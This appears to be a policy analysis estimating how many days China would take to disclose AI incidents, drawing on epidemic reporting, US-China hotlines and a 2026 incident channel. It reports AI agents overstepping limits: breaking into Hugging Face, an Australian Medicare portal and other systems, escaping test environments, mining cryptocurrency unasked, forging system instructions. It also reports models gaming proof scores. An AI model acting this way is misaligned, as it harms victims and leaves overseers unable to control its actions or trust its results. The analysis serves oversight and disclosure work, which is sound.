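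Two cases are too few to show whether the duty made a difference. The Wuhan outbreak was more alarming than H7N9, its cause was less certain, and it came just before a round of political meetings instead of just after one. Each of these differences alone would lead us to expect a slower report in 2020. Comparing either outbreak with SARS doesn't help much, because China had rewritten its own reporting rules before the IHR took effect, and reporting was already getting faster worldwide. A better test would need many similar outbreaks from before and after 2007, including some that governments hid and outsiders later uncovered.

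The duty to notify may have brought the first notice forward by a few days. It did much less to speed up the release of the genome and patient data that the WHO needed next.

### Hotlines in earlier crises

The United States and China have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998 and another between their defence ministries since 2008. In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. President Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for about a week.

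On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing at a Chinese base with its crew of 24. American officials could not reach their counterparts by telephone, and about twelve hours passed before a Chinese diplomat met the ambassador. American diplomats first saw the crew two days after the landing. China released the crew after 11 days, once Washington had sent a letter of regret, and returned the plane in pieces in July. China held all the physical evidence throughout, as it would if an AI incident began on a Chinese company's servers.

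The balloon of 2023 is closer to an AI incident, because something Chinese had strayed into another country. It entered American airspace on 28 January, and the Pentagon made this public on 2 February. China's foreign ministry gave its explanation the next day, six days after the balloon arrived. It said the balloon was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course, and expressed regret. An American fighter shot it down on 4 February. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on the secure line, but the Chinese side refused. China later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call. The two countries' defence ministers did not speak until 14 months later.

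Across these episodes, Chinese leaders appear to want a settled position before anyone speaks for them, which fits the crisis procedure that Michael Swaine describes. They also treat talks as something to grant or withhold. In August 2022, for example, Beijing suspended several military dialogues to protest the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan.

The lines have worked at other times. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, reached his Chinese counterpart by phone in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. In September 2024 China gave the Pentagon some notice before it fired a test missile into the Pacific. China wanted Milley's reassurance and had planned the missile test itself, and neither would be true of an AI accident that embarrassed a Chinese company.

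An existing line also failed to bring earlier news of COVID-19. The heads of the Chinese and American disease control agencies could call each other, but George Gao did not tell his American counterpart about the outbreak until 3 January 2020, the day the Chinese government briefed the WHO. The line was available on 31 December, so Gao probably lacked permission to use it.

### From Geneva to the September agreement

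The idea of an emergency line for AI dates from Xi Jinping and President Biden's meeting at Woodside, California, in November 2023. They authorised talks, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally regards any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". In November 2024, in Peru, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

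Sullivan said he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but that it showed little interest. This changed in spring 2026, after the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials from both countries quietly discussed reviving the emergency channel. A senior American official said at the time that its form and formality were "yet to be determined".

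A more specific proposal came on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that China's state news agency said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

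The leaders then met in Washington, and each government published its own account of the result. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House said the two countries had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used the same phrase with "AI" instead of "SI". The White House also promised another exchange of views "by November 2026", while the Chinese text said "in November 2026".

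The two texts match closely, and both omit "notification", the most important word in Bessent's proposal. A notification mechanism implies that a government will tell the other side about certain events, while a communication channel only gives it the means to do so. We can't tell from the published wording whether China refused a commitment to notify or the Americans dropped it as premature. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

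Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a column on a Chinese business site, suggests that an American mistake prompted the agreement. It cites a CNN report of 18 September about an American military analyst who had used an AI chatbot that spring. The chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and American forces had begun preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst stopped them. The column's only evidence of a connection is the order of dates. Still, Beijing may want the channel to receive warnings and explanations as well as give them.

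The column also says the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident is a grave threat to national security, and that nobody on the Chinese side had clearly taken charge of the hotline. On 28 September a foreign journalist asked China's foreign ministry whether the new arrangement reflected the narrower American approach to AI safety. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI and was willing to keep communicating with the Americans through channels such as the intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

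### Shenzhen and the November exchange

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to Sputnik's Chinese-language report, *美财政部长* (2026), the channel was meant to ensure that either side could warn the other promptly. "Promptly" is the closest either government has come to a deadline in public. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

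Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. That account does not mention the incident channel. Trump announced the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

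Bessent gave a more specific result on 20 November, when he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that this was not in any written statement after the talks. If the leaders made such an agreement, an outsider could not check its terms, and the same would be true of any private understanding about incidents.

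The exchange promised for November was a separate meeting of officials. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade consultations, and that the agenda and participants were under discussion. No other outlet seems to have given that date. Caixin's caption to a 24 November op-ed, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the exchange as due that month, so it had apparently not taken place at Shenzhen.

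As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that officials met on 27 November, though they may have met without announcing it. Nor does there appear to be any that the channel has a telephone number or staff, or has carried a first message. The next obvious occasion for an announcement would be the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump has said Xi will attend, according to the Russian newspaper AiF in *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

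### The channel compared with the health regulations

| Feature | International Health Regulations | Incident channel, as published by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One case of four listed diseases, or two yes answers to four questions | "AI incidents"; Bessent says "serious" ones; no definition |
| Deadline | 24 hours after assessment | None; Bessent says "promptly" |
| Recipient | The WHO, through a named national office | The other government; no named office |
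| Verification | The WHO can ask and is owed a first reply within 24 hours; no right of inspection | None announced |
| Unofficial reports | The WHO may use them after raising them with the government | No provision, though either side could ask |
| Confidentiality | The WHO withholds a notification from other states until set conditions are met | None announced |
| Penalty | None | None announced |

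The undefined trigger is probably the most serious gap, because an official who wants to wait needs only to doubt that an event qualifies. VOA reported suggestions from two American analysts. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Neither trigger would cover the invented case of the Chinese agent on German and Vietnamese servers, because the agent has not gained unauthorised access to systems in the United States or China and has not yet caused serious harm.

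That case also shows the limits of a hotline between two governments. Under the IHR, a country reports to the WHO, which can warn all the others. Germany would hear about the agent through the incident channel only if Beijing told Washington and Washington passed it on. George Chen, a consultant quoted by ABC News, thinks other countries may copy the US-China arrangement, which might eventually help.

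Reporting to the American government is also riskier for China than reporting to the WHO, because the American government can restrict chip exports, which the WHO cannot do. It did so again on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, and neither has announced any rule on this.

The claim that China is behind in AI could also be a reason to say little. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts China's claims that it has little interest in the most powerful AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. A government that describes such systems as an American concern would find it awkward to announce that a Chinese one had escaped.

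Victims could provide the verification. If an American company found a Chinese agent in its logs, Washington could use the channel to ask Beijing about it, much as the WHO asked about Wuhan on 1 January 2020. This may be the most valuable use of the channel, because Beijing would learn that the incident had already been discovered. But the IHR give a government 24 hours to reply, and the history of the military hotlines suggests that without such a limit Beijing could take a week or more to answer.

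The two governments could also set up routine contact, so that a message did not depend on a leader deciding to call. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff for this, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions. An engineer who reported minor incidents to a familiar counterpart every few weeks would attract less political attention than a minister calling for the first time. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would still want both leaders to hear quickly about an incident involving nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

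The current arrangement falls short of that. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue within trade consultations, whereas a Chinese company reports a cyber incident to the Cyberspace Administration of China. News of an AI incident would therefore have to pass from the internet regulator to China's trade officials before it reached the US Treasury. A trade dispute could also interrupt the dialogue, as the Taiwan dispute interrupted military talks in 2022. The two countries' trade truce has a deadline in January 2027, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* predicts more tension before then.

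Reciprocity gives Beijing one reason to use the channel. Most known incidents so far have involved American systems, so the first messages might well come from Washington. If China received prompt and useful warnings, it would have more to lose by concealing an incident of its own. But the American government cannot pass on what companies don't tell it. On 3 December the White House met the companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord and set dates for some of their commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. None of the announced commitments requires a company to tell the government about an incident.

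## An estimate in days for three kinds of AI incident

Neither government has published a deadline for the incident channel, so any estimate of how soon China would report an AI incident has to rest on past conduct. SARS and COVID-19 show how long Chinese officials took to report an outbreak. Several companies lost control of AI agents in 2026, and those cases show how long engineers and managers take to report an incident, though most of the companies are American.

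### Epidemic lags on one scale

The table puts the epidemic lags together, in days.

| Episode and end point | From the first event | From first official knowledge | From the centre's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS: notice to the WHO | 83 or 87 | 36 or 40 | 18 or 22 |
| SARS: WHO experts enter Guangdong | 137 | 90 | 72 |
| SARS: corrected Beijing count | 155 | 108 | 90 |
| H7N9: notice to the WHO, public release and sequences | 40 | No firm date | 2 |
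| COVID-19: Wuhan's public statement | 23 or 30 | 4 | 1 |
| COVID-19: information to the WHO | 26 or 33 | 7 | 4 |
| COVID-19: authorised release of the genome | 35 or 42 | 16 | 13 |
| COVID-19: announcement of spread between people | 43 or 50 | 24 | 21 |

For SARS and COVID-19, the information that showed how dangerous the disease was took roughly three to five times as long to come out as the first notice to the WHO, counting from when the central government knew of the outbreak. For H7N9, both took the same time.

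### AI incidents that became public in 2026

In the next table, the "first act" is the first known unauthorised act by the AI system, and the lags run from that date.

| Incident | First act | First public word, and from whom | Lag | Notice from the company running the AI | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July, the victim | 5 | 21 July | 10 |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 23 September, the Australian government | 97 | 10 September, by email to the agency | 84 |
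| Anthropic models breach three organisations | April | 30 July, Anthropic | 91 to 120 | 30 July | 91 to 120 |
| Agents on Tencent's cloud try to get around a map service's defences | 28 September | 4 October, outside researchers | 6 | 16 October | 18 |

The Anthropic dates come from *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). The range is wide because the breaches go back to an unspecified day in April. The count ends at the public announcement, so the three organisations may have heard earlier. Google has also disclosed that an AI model gained unauthorised access to three systems, but the lag can't be calculated without dates for the access and its discovery.

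Hugging Face's own AI tools detected the intrusion in its security data and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). The company could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not whose it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the break-in five days before OpenAI came forward.

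OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says that OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, one day before it told the public. The delay may have been longer than a day, because OpenAI (2026) also said that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity, and that discovery may have come earlier.

OpenAI was much slower with the Australian portal. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it had logged the breach by 12 August, 55 days after the agent got in, and 29 days later it emailed the agency at a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency told Australia's cyber security centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, and the prime minister told the public on 23 September. So a democratic government with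 nothing to hide about its own conduct still took 13 days to tell the public after the email arrived.

On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models but left out the Australian case. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that the company puts cases involving a third party on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying publication can be justified, since a public account may help attackers before the victim has fixed the vulnerability, but that doesn't explain why the victim itself had to wait 29 days.

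Technical details took longer in the Hugging Face case too. Hugging Face published a full timeline on 27 July, 11 days after its first notice. Two days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted that timeline with what OpenAI had released. OpenAI's 37-page account and a 91-page outside analysis both appeared on 26 August (Fortune, 2026), 36 days after OpenAI's first statement and 46 days after the intrusion.

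### What Chinese companies have made public

The Tencent case is the only one in the table from China. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) traced the agents to Tencent's cloud in *We found a Chinese fleet*. They published preliminary findings on 4 October, while the agents were still running, and a full report on 14 October. Tencent replied two days later. This was apparently the first rogue-agent incident that a major Chinese company had acknowledged, according to the Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. Tencent said the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting.

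Tencent's reply is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about how a serious incident would be disclosed. The agents were trying to find out which entrances people use at zoos and parks, most of their attempts failed, and the map service belongs to Alibaba, another Chinese company. Tencent risked little by admitting this, and outsiders had already published the evidence. Tencent also replied on X, which is blocked in mainland China, so its statement was aimed at foreigners.

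An earlier case may be a better example of voluntary disclosure. According to ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), developers affiliated with Alibaba found in March that one of their models had connected to an outside server without permission and was trying to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. If that is right, the developers found the behaviour and let it become known. But the account is brief and second-hand, and March may be when the press picked up the story rather than when the developers noticed, so we can't use it to estimate the delay between discovery and disclosure.

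It also seems to conflict with a Reuters review of more than 200 documents, which found no evidence that Chinese agents had independently escaped to the wider internet (*China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, The Straits Times). The two accounts may use different definitions of an escape. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned Reuters that incidents in China "might not be publicly reported".

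Chinese companies do describe smaller failures in technical papers. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, surveyed papers from 2026 and found DeepSeek the most forthcoming. DeepSeek reported that its model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub by a side route after developers denied it access, had tried to forge system instructions, and had brought down internal systems. Moonshot reported that early versions of Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training. Colville found no paper that admitted to an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment or causing an incident in someone else's systems. The papers don't show whether this hasn't happened or companies leave it out.

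### A starting estimate

The count below starts on the day the company's engineers understand what their system has done. "First notice" means the first time the company or the Chinese government tells the victim, a foreign government or the public that the incident happened, so a denial does not count.

The company has to report the incident to local authorities, they have to report it to Beijing, and Beijing has to decide to tell others.

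| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company tells the authorities | 1 (OpenAI on Hugging Face) | 5 | 29 (OpenAI on Medicare) |
| Report reaches Beijing | 0 (the cyber rules, if everyone obeys) | 3 (COVID-19) | 18 (SARS) |
| Beijing gives notice | 2 (H7N9) | 4 (COVID-19) | 22 (SARS) |
| Total, in days | 3 | 12 | 69 |

The 5 in the top row is the geometric mean of 1 and 29 (the square root of their product). The geometric mean suits quantities that differ by large multiples, because an ordinary average (15 days) would mostly reflect the slower case.

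The top row is the weakest because it uses the time an American company took to tell outsiders to estimate how long a Chinese company would take to tell its regulator. A Chinese company has a legal deadline of hours for grave incidents, which ought to make it faster. But hospitals in Wuhan missed a two-hour deadline in 2019, so the middle column doesn't assume that a deadline would speed up reporting. The slow column assumes that every step goes as badly as it ever has. That may be realistic, since whatever frightened the company would probably frighten the province too.

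The estimate puts technical details 11 days after first notice in the fast column, based on Hugging Face's timeline, 36 days in the middle column, based on OpenAI's report, and 54 days in the slow column, based on how long WHO experts waited to enter Guangdong after the ministry's notice. The epidemics are a poor guide to the fast end because a laboratory can send a genome as soon as it has read it, whereas somebody has to reconstruct an agent's actions from thousands of log entries. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later changed its dates for the attack and its description of the data involved. A Chinese company would know that its first version might also contain mistakes, and that officials could blame it for them.

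### An agent from China enters a foreign hospital network

Suppose an agent that a Chinese company is testing gets onto the internet and into the network of a hospital in Manila. Some of the hospital's systems stop working.

The hospital would probably notice before the company did, but it might not know where the agent came from. Hugging Face, which has far more expertise than most hospitals, could not identify the agent's owner. Eicher and colleagues traced agents to Tencent partly because the agents had been running their code through a public security-scanning website, and the agents' clocks also suggested an East Asian time zone. Some of the agents identified themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model, probably wrongly. A hospital that believed such a claim could accuse an American company.

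Once an outsider traces the intrusion, China gains little by staying silent. Eicher and colleagues took 16 days from the first activity to produce their full report. Tencent then replied in 2 days, and in 2003 the leadership took up to 9 days to change course after *Time* published Jiang Yanyong's figures. If the response is as slow as in 2003, an acknowledgement would come within about 25 days of the intrusion, and so within 25 days of the company learning of it. This cuts the slow figure from 69 days to 25. The middle figure drops by about 3 days, on the guess that a company that reads about the hospital in the news will check its own logs sooner.

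However, the intrusion could be mistaken for a state attack, so a city official or an internet regulator would not want to explain it to another government without approval from the leadership. To account for this delay, the estimate adds 7 days to the slow figure, about as long as Jiang Zemin took to accept President Clinton's call in 1999. It also adds 3 days, which is a guess, to the middle figure.

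| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 3 | 12 | 69 |
| Outsiders find and trace the intrusion | 0 | −3 | −44 |
| Leaders have to approve the message | 0 | +3 | +7 |
| First notice, in days | 3 | 12 | 32 |
| Technical details, in days | 14 | 48 | 86 |

If the agent only copied files and the hospital noticed nothing, the 44 days count again, and the slow estimate is 76 days. Australia waited 84 days from the break-in.

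The hospital might get some help before it got any technical details. If the agent had used an unpublished software flaw, the company could lawfully explain the flaw to the software's maker, but not to the hospital, and the maker could release a fix within days.

China might also never acknowledge the incident. Beijing routinely rejects accusations of hacking, and it could truthfully deny attacking the hospital while concealing that the company's agent did. Suppose the hospital has a 75% chance of noticing and tracing the intrusion, and that China would disclose a traced intrusion 80% of the time and an untraced one 40% of the time. The chance that China discloses the incident at all is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 70%. All three inputs are guesses, but the result depends more on whether anyone traces the intrusion than on how honest the company is.

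### A system escapes control inside a Chinese laboratory

Suppose a model being tested by a company in Hangzhou breaks out of its test environment and spreads across the company's servers for two days before engineers shut it down. No systems outside the company fail.

The engineers know at once, and perhaps a cloud provider does too. Nobody abroad could detect the escape directly. Foreign researchers who later obtained the model might see a tendency to break out, as Frontier Security did with Kimi K3, but they would not learn about the two days in Hangzhou. The cyber rules might not require the company to report the escape.

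Disclosure would mostly hurt the company's reputation. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese companies are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" and already struggle to win trust abroad (Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026). Since nobody is likely to find out about the incident otherwise, the company has little reason to disclose it.

If news of an escape does come out, it will probably be in a paragraph of a technical paper, so the timing depends on when the company next publishes one. If the company publishes every six months, an escape at a random time would be disclosed after 91 days on average and 182 at most. Those are the middle and slow figures, and they replace the starting estimate, which assumed a report passing up through the government. The fast figure is 12 days, the middle of the starting estimate. It applies if the company reports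 the escape to the government anyway and Beijing decides to tell Washington, for example to show that the incident channel works.

The paper would give some technical details at the same time as the notice, but the logs and the model would probably stay private for good. If the news came through the government, details would follow about 36 days after the notice, for a total of 48 days.

There is perhaps a one in four chance that an escape like this becomes public within a year. Chinese companies report small escapes fairly readily, but Colville found gaps even in those reports. Moonshot described its trouble controlling its agent but didn't mention the agent's tendency to look for answers outside its test environment. MiniMax disclosed that its models gamed their scores in mathematical proofs but didn't say whether they had tried to escape. A two-day loss of control would be much more embarrassing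 than what either company left out.

### A Chinese developer finds a dangerous capability

In this case, engineers testing an unreleased model find that it can break into hospital networks without help, or that it gives workable instructions for making a pathogen, but no harm has occurred yet.

At first, only the developer and any government evaluators who see the model know about the capability. People abroad learn nothing unless the company releases the model's weights, the files needed to run it. Foreign laboratories can then test for the capability themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute already compares open-weight and closed models on long simulated cyberattacks.

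The company can also remove the danger without telling anyone. AFP reported that some Chinese companies are scaling back their models' hacking abilities. This makes the released model safer but leaves other governments unaware that a Chinese laboratory knows how to build the more dangerous version.

China would lose more by disclosing this kind of incident than the other two, because a rival would learn what China can do. A model that finds software flaws is valuable to the state as well as dangerous. Z.ai kept a public list of vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said the list included only flaws already known to the public. According to Colville, the company later took the list down and now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases.

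The closest parallel in the epidemics is the release of fuller information, which took three to five times as long as the first notice. Multiplying the starting estimates of 3, 12 and 69 days by 3, 4 and 5 respectively gives 9, 48 and 345 days. This estimate leaves out H7N9 because the WHO's rules named new influenzas in advance, and no rule does the same for AI capabilities.

If the model is released, others can run their own tests, so the technical details effectively come out with it. For a model that stays inside the company, adding the same 11, 36 and 54 days gives estimates of 20, 84 and 399 days, but it is more likely that the details never come out than that they come out at any of these times.

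Suppose the company releases the model half the time, acknowledges the capability after half of those releases, and discloses it 15% of the time when it keeps the model private. The chance of any notice is then 0.25 + 0.075, or about one in three.

### How weak the figures are

| Case | First notice, in days | Technical details, in days | Chance of any notice within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in a foreign hospital | 3 to 32, middle 12 | 14 to 86, middle 48 | About 70% |
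| Escape inside a laboratory | 12 to 182, middle 91 | 48 to 182, partial | About 25% |
| Dangerous capability | 9 to 345, middle 48 | 20 to 399, middle 84 | About 33% |

The day counts apply only if China discloses the incident. For the laboratory escape and the dangerous capability, the last column matters more than the others.

Three epidemics are a very small sample. Even on the generous assumption that the next case comes from the same process as SARS, H7N9 and COVID-19, with nothing to tell the four apart in advance, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from fastest to slowest. It has a one in four chance of being slower than SARS and a one in four chance of being faster than H7N9. Beijing's own delay would therefore have only a 50% chance of falling within the 2 to 22 days, before allowing for any difference between a virus and a computer program.

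The estimates also depend on single episodes. Without SARS, which happened before China rewrote its reporting rules, the slow starting estimate falls from 69 days to 36 and the middle estimate hardly changes. Without the Medicare portal, the only source for a long delay inside a company, the middle estimate falls from 12 days to 8. No Chinese company has yet had to report a serious incident that harmed foreigners, so these episodes don't test the step that matters most.

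### Events that should change the estimate

The first serious Chinese AI incident with victims abroad would count for about as much as all the existing evidence combined, because it would match both the kind of event and the country being estimated. With equal weights, the revised estimate is the geometric mean of the new delay and the current middle estimate of 12 days. A notice after 3 days would lower the estimate to 6 days, and one after 48 days would raise it to 24. If a foreign government showed that a Chinese company had known about an intrusion for 90 days, the estimate would rise to about 33.

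For escapes inside a laboratory, new cases should change the estimated chance of disclosure more than the estimated number of days. The estimate of one in four is roughly what an observer would believe after seeing companies disclose one such escape and hide three. It would rise to two in five if a company reported a further escape itself, and fall to one in five if a further escape came out only through a leak. A zoo search that outsiders caught, like Tencent's, should hardly change it.

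Agreements and rules should move the estimate less. If the two leaders published a definition of an incident at the G20 summit in December, named a contact office in each country and set a 24-hour limit, Beijing's step in the hospital case might shrink from 4 days to 1, and the middle figure from 12 to 9. That assumes the victim is American, or that Washington passes the warning on. Another general statement in favour of communication should not change the estimate.

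A Chinese rule requiring companies to report escapes and near misses, including harmless ones, could shorten the company's step by up to 4 days, and would shorten the delay in the laboratory case more than the channel would. Until there is evidence that companies comply, a 2-day reduction is a safer guess.

If the trade truce lapsed in January 2027 and Beijing suspended the AI dialogue, disclosure in the hospital case should take about a week longer, the length of time Clinton waited for Jiang. The middle estimate would rise from 12 days to 19.
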